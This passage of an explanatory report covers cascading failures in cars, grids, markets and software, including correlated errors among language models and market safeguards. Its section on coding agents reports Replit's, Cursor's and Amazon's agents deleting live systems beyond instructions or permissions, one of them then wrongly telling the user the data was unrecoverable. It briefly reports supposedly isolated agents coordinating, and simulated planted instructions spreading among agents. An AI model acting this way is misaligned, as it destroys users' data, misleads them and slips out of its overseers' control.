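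Waymo wants its cars to look safe, but its method holds up fairly well. It raised the human injury-crash rate on the assumption that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. They had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute had to rely on Waymo for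 the mileage because federal rules don't require companies to report it, and it thinks the present data are not good enough for monitoring a much larger fleet.

Neither result helps much in assessing the failures described above. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer there. The analysis also counts only crashes in which something touches a Waymo car, so it would leave out an ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind a stalled robotaxi.

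A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still fail all at once. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year. At the rates above, it would have 67 injury crashes a year and human drivers would have 377, or 670 and 3,770 over ten years. If a faulty update then caused 3,100 more injury crashes in one afternoon of that decade, the fleet's total would also be 3,770, making it as safe as human drivers on average. But within a few hours, hospitals would receive the injured from as many crashes as human drivers would have in more than eight years.

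The example also works in Waymo's favor, because more than two-thirds of the cars in a fleet that size would have to hurt somebody that afternoon to cancel out the safety benefit. Nothing close to that has happened, and it is much less likely with cars that stop when they are confused than with cars that keep going. Someone choosing how to cross town should probably go by the average and prefer the robotaxi, but a city's emergency planners have more reason to worry about an afternoon when many cars fail at once.

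The 271.3 million miles also provide less evidence about shared failures than about ordinary crashes. If 4,000 cars drive for a year, Waymo learns a lot about what happens when someone runs a red light, because that occurs many times in many places, but it sees only one year's worth of citywide blackouts, however many cars it has.

### Agents that delete things

AI coding agents can do damage with a single command. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized, said the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

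In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of a small software company, PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude. It had run into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access key from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key could also be used to delete stored data.

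The most disputed case involves Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. Engineers had reportedly let it change a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. It added that the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in China. The interruption was much smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which ordinary programs caused.

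Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous. The two accounts are still compatible, because they mostly agree on what happened and disagree about what to call the cause. Either narrower permissions or a more sensible decision by Kiro would have prevented the harm. The same is true of Replit's agent and the one at PocketOS.

The AI's judgment mattered, although Amazon is right that people and simple scripts delete the wrong things too, as Cloudflare's cleanup job did in February 2026. Most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a minor problem, and companies have long relied on that hesitation when they gave employees more access than they needed. An agent may not hesitate, and it can finish before anyone has read what it plans to do. So while excessive permissions better explain how the damage was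 possible, the AI's poor judgment better explains why it happened that day. Amazon addressed both by starting to require a second person's review for access to live systems.

### Has AI caused a large cascade?

As of early December 2026, no large cascade is publicly known to have begun with an AI system's decision. The agents' deletions hurt individual companies or a single service and did not spread. The stoppages in San Francisco come closest, because stalled cars delayed other cars and emergency crews, but they began with a fire and stayed within one city.

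Some of the larger failures had some connection to AI, but AI did not cause them. An oversized file meant for a machine learning model caused Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, but the model made no mistake. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its outage in November 2026.

This is less reassuring than it might seem. AI has acted alone in important systems for only a few years, and on power grids, where a cascade could do the most harm, it still mostly advises. Companies also investigate most of their own failures and decide what to publish. If an AI agent writes faulty code that brings down a service months later, the public report will probably describe a software defect and may not mention that an AI wrote the code.

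## Will AI systems from the same few makers fail together?

A few AI models now support products in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80% of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. If one of the three released a faulty model, many of its customers' products could go wrong on the same day, as computers running CrowdStrike's software did. Keeping a rival's model in reserve would help a customer only if that model didn't have the same weakness.

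AI systems can also fail together because they react to one another, even if they share no weakness. Researchers have measured shared mistakes in hundreds of models, but most of what they know about these reactions comes from theorems, simulations and invented scenarios.

### Errors that don't cancel

When many systems each make a small error, the errors partly cancel, and how well they cancel depends on their correlation, r. It is 0 if one system's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. For N systems whose errors have variance s² (the square of the standard deviation) and whose pairs all have correlation r, the variance of the average error is

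s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

The variance of the summed errors contains N terms of s², one for each system, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair of systems. Averaging the errors divides this variance by N², which gives the formula s²[r + (1 − r)/N]. Adding systems shrinks (1 − r)/N toward zero, but the variance never falls below r·s².

Suppose 100 utilities each use an AI system to forecast tomorrow's demand, and each system's error has a standard deviation of 10 MW. If r, the correlation between any two systems' errors, is 0, the average error has a standard deviation of 1 MW, and the 100 errors typically add up to about 100 MW. If r is 0.3, the variance of the average error is 0.307 times that of a single system's error. The average error then has a standard deviation of 5.5 MW, and the total is typically about 554 MW. Errors average out only as well as they would across about three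 independent systems (1/0.307), and a million systems would hardly do better. If r is 1, the systems all err together or not at all, as machines that share a single flaw do.

Measured correlations between AI models are often higher than 0.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from separate research, and because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

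*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by having models estimate quantities that have a definite answer. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones. For repeated answers from a single model, the correlation was 0.91. Using several models is therefore better than asking one model many times, but their shared errors greatly limit the benefit.

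### Different makers, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 71 language models (the type of AI behind chatbots) that answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten choices, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. These are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as r in the formula.

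Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points in the smaller set and seven in the larger. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right, and two good models may both avoid the clearly wrong ones and choose the same plausible one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

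*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that simply followed the gap between price and value. The remainder was more alike in more capable models, while sharing a maker made no significant difference. Seven models are too few to show that the maker is irrelevant, and Kim and colleagues found a small effect of sharing a maker when they tested far more models.

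*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests models as judges of which of two answers is better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, the correlation was only 0.07. So buyers can find models whose errors are largely unrelated, but in this test that meant accepting a less accurate model, which few will want to do.

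Even r can understate the risk of all the systems failing together, because it compares only two at a time. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, so that r is 0 for every pair. With those same correlations, all three might fail together a quarter of the time or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and then tests 67 models from 21 developers on 330 math problems. All 67 got the same problem wrong 5.2% of the time, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The result rests on 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could make every model look wrong, but it suggests that all the models fail on some problems for a common reason.

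This limits what a company can gain by polling several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

Shared mistakes also weaken Vinge's case for varied software, because AI now writes so much code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent faults would have allowed.

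These errors all come from tests that every model took. Systems in different cities fail together only if they face the same problem at about the same time, so a single dark traffic signal is less of a concern than a citywide blackout. No study here measures how often that happens in real infrastructure.

### A better tool can make everyone worse off

The worry about monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Computer security experts borrowed the comparison long ago. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies it to algorithms and shows mathematically that monoculture can do harm even without a shock such as a disease.

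In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem is that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose to use, although they would hire better people overall if neither did.

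Suppose one candidate is strong and two are weak. Each human evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and third 15% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them hires the strong candidate unless she is ranked last. This happens 85% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the firm that goes first hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm ranks the remaining two candidates itself and picks her 70% of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her 88% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7). But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm if the other keeps it, since its own chance of hiring her would fall from 42.5% to 40.5%.

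The loss in this example is small, and a later theorem limits how large it can get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) prove that in a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total. They find this reassuring, and for hiring it may be. But the proof assumes that every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate that assumption without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a hidden flaw that reverses a model's judgment in an emergency.

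### When agents react to one another

AI agents can also cause trouble together even when each of them is right. Ross and colleagues use a simple equation in which agents push a price toward its true value, and their average push is λ times the remaining gap. The gap after each round is then (1 − λ) times the gap before it. If the price is $20 too low and λ is 0.5, the gap shrinks to $10, then $5, then $2.50. If λ is 2.5, the price overshoots by $30, then falls $45 short, then overshoots by $67.50. The swings grow because the agents together push too hard, even though each one pushes in the right direction every time.

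Prices did not run away like this in the researchers' simulations. The equation also applies to more than prices. For example, if home batteries all start charging when electricity is cheap, they could make it expensive and then all stop charging.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes four ways a future power grid could go wrong if AI agents trade electricity on it: agents could make prices volatile by following each other's trades, keep prices high without explicitly agreeing to, produce chaotic prices because they are of different kinds, or develop a form of communication that nobody designed. The chaotic case is a warning that variety among agents can contribute to a failure.

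These scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't show how likely such failures are. The paper's introduction suggests that a mistake in such a grid could cause a widespread blackout and bring society to a complete halt, but at least one grid, PJM's, has absorbed several sudden drops in demand.

In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace. They also ran a small experiment on how errors build up along a chain. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them after each rewrite. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which someone who checked only one rewrite could easily miss. GPT-3.5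 is now very old, so a current model would probably lose less.

Errors planted deliberately can spread faster. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations of up to a million agents in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through ordinary exchanges between agents. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size, as it would if the number of affected agents doubled at each step.

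Nagaraj and Lee prove theorems about agents that defer to one another. In the simplest model of this kind, each agent adds to its own judgment a fraction w of the others' average action. A small push in one direction then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w), the same formula as for a cascade with branching ratio w. Nagaraj and Lee's more worrying result is that agents that defer more when conditions are bad start to move together even without a shared shock. These results depend on the models' assumptions, and nobody has measured w for real agents.

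Keeping agents apart may not prevent these problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another.

### Markets full of language models

Trading is the best-studied case, partly because AI agents already trade. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

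Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. The price stayed closer to the true value when language models made up more of the market. The researchers then showed every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the price in a market of only language models was five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders.

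This was a harsh test because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. It also used copies of one model at a time, so it shows the danger of a shared source of information more than that of a shared maker.

Wang and Saxena compared models from three makers: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They recorded what each model did in 108 market situations, then simulated hundreds of agents that behaved as the models had, each holding 300 shares and making a decision every four minutes. They also simulated a large outside sale that lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by 17.3%. With Gemini agents it fell by 10.8%, and GPT agents made no difference. DeepSeek often sold when it was already losing money and the price was dropping sharply, while GPT never traded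 on price changes alone.

The choice of maker mattered a lot when agents reacted to prices, but much less when they reacted to news. When shown an unsourced report that a company was under investigation for its accounting, GPT sold in 77% of cases and the other two models sold in every case, nearly always the whole holding. With 300 or more agents, the false report caused the price to fall by at least 5% in every run, whichever model they used. The same market could absorb a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a fall of just 2.6%. The 300 agents held only 90,000 shares in total, but their orders all arrived within about four minutes.

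The exact numbers don't mean much, because the simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded stock and each agent's behavior in a given situation was based on only nine answers. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of the field, describes such simulations as better for suggesting hypotheses than for making predictions. Data from real markets could test such hypotheses, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) finds that no study it reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live trading.

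### Could AI stop a cascade instead?

Some experiments suggest that language models would calm markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herd behavior with AI agents in place of people. The agents relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do. This could mean fewer price bubbles, though the agents also had some human biases and herded under certain instructions.

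In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices in experimental markets where language models traded stayed near their true value, and bubbles were weaker than in human markets. But the models' strategies also varied less than people's, which could be a problem when a shared strategy fails.

The type of AI also matters. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Investors that learned by trial and error withdrew too much and made the fund more fragile when there was a risk of default. Language models held more varied beliefs, so they coordinated less, but they were harder to predict.

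Wang and Saxena's study has the clearest example of an AI reasoning about news that a fixed rule would have acted on. They showed the three models two old hoaxes, a 2013 report of an attack on the White House and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. GPT held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and in 307 of them it wrote that the report needed confirmation, so a market of GPT agents would have ignored both hoaxes.

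The models were not reliably cautious. GPT sold everything each time it saw a fake company press release from 2000. Gemini's caution may have come mostly from memory of the White House hoax. It sold in 28% of cases when the hoax named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the researchers replaced his name with "the President".

AI could plausibly help stop cascades in physical infrastructure, but this is mostly untested. An AI system that read every message might have noticed the trouble sooner at Knight Capital and in FirstEnergy's control room, where people missed early warnings. There is no publicly known case of AI stopping a large cascade, although a success would be easy to overlook because little would happen. Thapa and colleagues also point out that researchers often test AI in controlled settings, while infrastructure operators have old equipment, incomplete data and systems they can't shut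 down for a trial.

How much AI can help depends on how much time there is. If each failure causes two more ten minutes later, an AI system that responded in five minutes would stop the cascade after one failure, instead of the 15 in the earlier example with a human operator. But in Spain, the grid went from the first disconnected transformer to losing its lines to France in 24 seconds. Wang and Saxena's agents work on a four-minute cycle, based on the measured speed of a popular trading design in which several AI agents discuss each decision. A single model can answer much faster, but relays act in a fraction of a second, so any reasoning would have to be finished before the cascade began.

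### How far does the flash crash apply?

In the 2010 flash crash, Waddell & Reed's program sold without regard to price or time. A reasoning system would probably have avoided that crude mistake, and even a mediocre AI agent might have noticed that the price was collapsing and slowed down.

But some of the worst damage that day came from traders who did stop to think. It was sensible for each market maker that distrusted the prices to leave the market, but together their exits left almost nobody to buy. An AI agent that understood the situation perfectly might have left even sooner, because better reasoning can prevent a blind reaction but doesn't remove the advantage of getting out first.

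Someone can also mislead an AI agent that reads the news by writing a sentence, such as a false headline. The 2010 program looked only at trading volume, so a false headline would have had no direct effect on it. An agent that reads the news can still be more careful than a fixed rule, as GPT was with the two hoaxes.

The comparison is weaker on speed. Wang and Saxena's agents took about as long to make one decision as the main plunge lasted in 2010, but they still caused crashes because they all sold during the same few minutes.

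Outside finance, the comparison works best where many systems watch a signal that their own actions change, as traders do with a price. Voltage on a power grid is such a signal. In the Spanish blackout, each loss of generation raised it further. AI agents that control batteries or heating could get into the same kind of feedback loop. This couldn't happen with AI systems that read X-rays in different hospitals, because one hospital's diagnosis doesn't change another's X-rays. But they could all miss the same disease if they used the same model, and as Thapa and colleagues warn, a map of the physical connections between hospitals would not show this risk.

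## What stops a cascade, and how well does it work?

Engineers and regulators have four main ways to contain a large failure: slow it down, limit how far it spreads, stop machines from retrying too soon, or make the machines less alike. All four have drawbacks, and some have caused new problems. Different failures also need different safeguards. A pause gives traders who are reacting to one another's sales time to check whether a price is real, but it does nothing about a flaw in an AI model that many hospitals share.

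### Pausing the market

The five-second pause in Chicago helped end the 2010 flash crash, and regulators soon extended the idea to individual shares. The SEC says it approved five-minute pauses in June 2010 for shares whose price moved sharply within five minutes. In 2012 it approved a stricter system that keeps each share's price within a band. Under the LULD Plan, the agreement among exchanges that governs the bands, a share's main exchange stops trading in it for five minutes if trading doesn't move away from the edge of the band within 15 seconds. The SEC also banned the stub quotes that had let shares sell for a penny.

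These safeguards can interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, precautions against a sell-off delayed the opening of many shares on the New York Stock Exchange. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half the securities held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading on time. Without prices for those securities, traders had trouble working out what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, which set off 1,278 trading halts.

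The whole American market has had a circuit breaker since 1988, the year after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. It did not halt trading in the flash crash, when the Dow lost about 9%, because the first trigger was then a 10% fall. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the big sale began at 2:32. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first two halts can happen only until 3:25 p.m.

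The market hit the 7% limit four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the US exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, found that every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices also fluctuated less after trading resumed. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm.

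The exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt. The index closed down more than the 7% limit on three of the four days, including a 12% fall on March 16. The halts may still have helped, since a pause can give people time to find buyers even though it can't undo bad news.

The halts also reached the futures market late. Share trading stopped automatically, but CME, which runs the futures market in Chicago, did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff manually halted trading after hearing the news on a conference call, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. The delays did little damage in 2020, but they could matter more in a crash like the one in 2010, when the steepest part lasted only four and a half minutes.

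### China's four days

The prospect of a trading halt can encourage the selling that the halt is supposed to prevent. Traders who need to sell and expect a halt soon will sell before it begins, which pushes the price toward the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced market-wide trading halts on January 1, 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% it stopped for the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index hit the first limit at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, the index hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for about 13 minutes that day.

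The regulator suspended the rule that evening. BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, reported that share prices had by then fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator denied that the halts were the main reason for the slump but admitted that their "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one.

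Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a limit, sudden jumps became more likely, though ordinary volatility did not rise and prices were no more likely to fall than before. Demand for immediate trades rose, while the supply of standing orders hardly changed. The researchers did not find this pattern in a comparison period when China had no halts, although the index had moved far enough to trigger one.

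This is fairly good evidence that some traders rushed, but it comes from only two days with halts. Kim, Suardi and Zhao studied the same two days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and concluded that the halts failed to stabilize the market and made prices take longer to reflect the available information.

The American halts seem not to have had this effect. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. Only the halt on March 18, shortly before 1 p.m., gave traders much time to anticipate it.

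The distance between the limits may explain much of the difference. After the first Chinese halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, whereas the next American limit is six points away and brings only another 15-minute pause. American limits were once close together too. On October 27, 1997, the exchanges halted trading after the Dow had fallen about 4.5%. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the total fall reached 7.2%, which closed the market for the day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group notes that the low, closely spaced limits may have added to the selling. The exchanges moved them much further apart the next year.

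South Korea's limits are widely spaced, at 8%, 15% and 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Even so, The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports ten halts this year, the latest on November 6, when technology shares fell after a rout on Wall Street. Prices that fall because investors have learned something will probably keep falling after a pause. Hui Chen of MIT asked whether the American market had needed to stop so often in 2020, during a real economic shock. MIT Sloan describes a model he built with colleagues in which the mere existence of a halt rule generally lowers prices.

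### A few machines first

A pause can't help a computer that has already crashed, so in a common-cause failure the best chance to limit the damage is before most machines have received the fault.

Before its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 updates a day, according to Techstrong.it. It now releases them in stages and withdraws an update if problems appear, a company executive told Congress, according to SecurityWeek. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines it crashed, and had then been withdrawn, only 85,000 would have crashed. Repairing them at 15 minutes each would have taken technicians about 21,000 hours, instead of more than two million.

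The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a group of 1,000 machines has less than a 10% chance of including one that crashes. A group of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Missing such a rare fault usually matters little, because it would crash only about 850 machines out of 8.5 million. A fault that is rare in the first group but common elsewhere is worse. For example, a company that tests every update on office laptops may miss a fault that crashes its airport check-in desks.

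Some faults also appear only under conditions that a short test won't produce. The defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 stopped servers only under heavy load, so a test run when load was light would have missed it.

Staging updates delays protection for some customers. At 12 updates a day, a new one goes out every two hours. If each takes four hours to reach everybody, two are always rolling out at once, and the last customers go four hours without protection against an attack that CrowdStrike already knows about. A company can shorten the wait for urgent updates, but these are also more likely to contain mistakes.

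Automatic rollback, which restores the previous version when something goes wrong, works only on machines that can still follow instructions, and CrowdStrike's crashed machines couldn't. According to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*, the company's software can now detect that a computer keeps crashing and switch to a safe mode. CrowdStrike also hired two outside security firms to review its code and release process. No failure of comparable size has tested these changes.

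### Out of the kernel

Microsoft is trying to limit the harm from such mistakes. On November 17, 2026, it released a platform that lets security products do some of their work outside the Windows kernel, where a crash is less likely to stop the whole computer. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that Windows notifies a security product of events such as file changes, which the product can then block. Windows can also try to recover automatically if a security product causes problems during startup.

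The work took more than two years after the CrowdStrike outage, and most customers will not benefit yet. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their first products on the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike planned to release its own early in 2027. CrowdStrike's technology chief said the platform would "augment" the company's kernel-level protection, which suggests that some of its code will stay in the kernel.

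Security companies have reasons to hesitate before moving their software out of the kernel. Before the release, Channel Dive quoted Windows experts who warned that software outside the kernel is slower, can monitor less and is easier for malicious programs to disable. One of them, Pavel Yosifovich, said that it may detect a short-lived malicious program too late to stop it. Microsoft's platform partly addresses these concerns by letting products block events, but nobody yet knows how well it will resist attacks. The platform also creates a new risk, because products from eight competing companies, including Microsoft, are due to rely on the same Windows components, and a flaw in those components could affect all of them.

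### Cutting some off to save the rest

Grid operators use load shedding to limit how far a failure spreads. If power plants shut down and the frequency falls, relays disconnect some customers in stages until demand matches the remaining supply. In continental Europe, this starts automatically when the frequency drops from 50 cycles a second to 49.

Deliberately cutting power to some customers early enough can prevent a much larger blackout. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, before the Sammis-Star line failed, might have averted it. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW eventually lost. But operators must be willing to black out a city to prevent a failure that might not happen, and FirstEnergy's operators didn't know their system was in trouble.

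Splitting the grid can also keep part of it running. On November 4, 2006, a German operator switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines overloaded, and within seconds the European grid broke into three parts. The western part was short of about 9,000 MW. Automatic load shedding cut off some 15 million households there but kept the rest supplied, and operators rejoined the three parts in under 40 minutes. Nobody had planned the split, but it worked because each part could balance its own supply and demand. An area that imports most of its power would probably have blacked out.

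In Spain in 2025, load shedding worked as designed but didn't help, because the problem was high voltage. Rooftop solar panels can also make load shedding worsen a shortage, because on a sunny afternoon a neighborhood may send more power to the grid than it takes. Relays that cut off neighborhoods according to a list made years ago can't detect which ones are supplying power.

### Waiting before trying again

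Overloaded computer services, too, can avoid failing by refusing some requests. They can also have their users' software send requests less often, an option the grid mostly lacks.

The service in the earlier example can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700, but it stays overloaded because users' software sends each request twice. One remedy is exponential backoff, in which the software waits before trying again and doubles the wait after each failure, from one second to two, then four. The waits also need to vary at random. If 5,000 programs lose their connection at the same moment and all wait exactly four seconds, the service then receives 5,000 requests at once. It has room for only 300 extra requests a second, so the programs need to spread their attempts over at least 17 seconds.

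Waiting delays retries but doesn't reduce their number. In a long outage new users keep arriving, and if their software eventually sends every request twice, the load still averages 1,400 requests a second. A strict limit on retries solves this. If software can send at most one retry for every ten new requests, the load never exceeds 770 requests a second and the service recovers without help.

Retry limits matter most in software with several layers. If an app tries three times to reach a service, which tries three times to reach a second service, which tries three times to reach a database, one tap can result in 27 requests to the database. Each layer's behavior looks reasonable by itself. Engineers can avoid the problem by allowing retries in only one layer.

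Limiting retries does little harm, since only a few users see an error message that another attempt would have prevented. The main difficulty is that the owner of an overloaded service seldom controls the software that calls it. In 2016, for example, Dyn couldn't change how computers around the world repeated their requests. A service in that position can only reject requests quickly, before it wastes capacity on them.

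### Two suppliers instead of one

Companies can protect themselves from a supplier's mistakes by using more than one supplier, the kind of variety that Vinge trusted in 2005.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 computers running the same security product, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update stops them all. If the hospital switches half of them to an equally reliable product that fails independently of the first, the yearly chance of losing all 1,000 falls from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of losing at least half roughly doubles, to 2%, and the average loss is still ten computers a year.

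That is a good trade if the hospital can treat patients with half its computers, but a bad one if the work has to pass through both halves. In that case, a failure in either product stops everything, so adding the second doubles the risk. The network whose mismatched routers grounded American flights in November 2026 had this problem because it needed both types.

Variety also costs money every year, even if nothing fails. The hospital pays for two contracts, trains its staff on two products and installs two sets of updates. Attackers also get a second product to search for flaws.

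The arithmetic also assumes that the two products fail independently, but software often doesn't. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program, then ran a million tests on each. The versions were mostly very reliable, but they failed on the same tests far more often than independent programs would have, because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Different AI models also make some of the same mistakes when they write software.

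Products that look different can also depend on the same supplier, as when the AWS outage disrupted both Slack and Snapchat. A customer who wants an independent backup therefore has to find out what its suppliers rely on, and those suppliers may not know.

Vinge guessed that varied software would prevent a complete failure, though he still expected serious disruptions. His guess has held up so far, even in the CrowdStrike outage. But few failures are complete, and variety has been a much weaker defense against many systems failing at once. It is weakest where companies have moved from running their own systems to sharing a few large ones, an arrangement that was much less common in 2005.

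### What the law requires

Many of these safeguards protect other people more than they protect whoever pays for them. A law can correct this mismatch, for example by making sellers responsible for insecure cameras.

Since April 2024, British law has barred companies from selling consumers connected devices that share an easily guessed password. Each device must have its own password, or the buyer must set one. Sellers must also state how long a device will receive security updates, but the law sets no minimum. The password rule targets the weakness that the Mirai botnet exploited in 2016. It doesn't cover devices people already own, and newer botnets also break in by other methods.

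The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, covering most products with software in them, from toys to routers. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. When the main duties start on December 11, 2027, manufacturers will have to sell products that are secure as delivered and, in most cases, fix flaws for at least five years. Where appropriate, products must also install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. This should help with forgotten cameras, which nobody updates by hand. But it also gives many more manufacturers a way to reach all their devices quickly, which can spread a faulty update as fast as a fix, as happened at CrowdStrike. This makes staged rollouts more important, but the law does not spell out how to do them.

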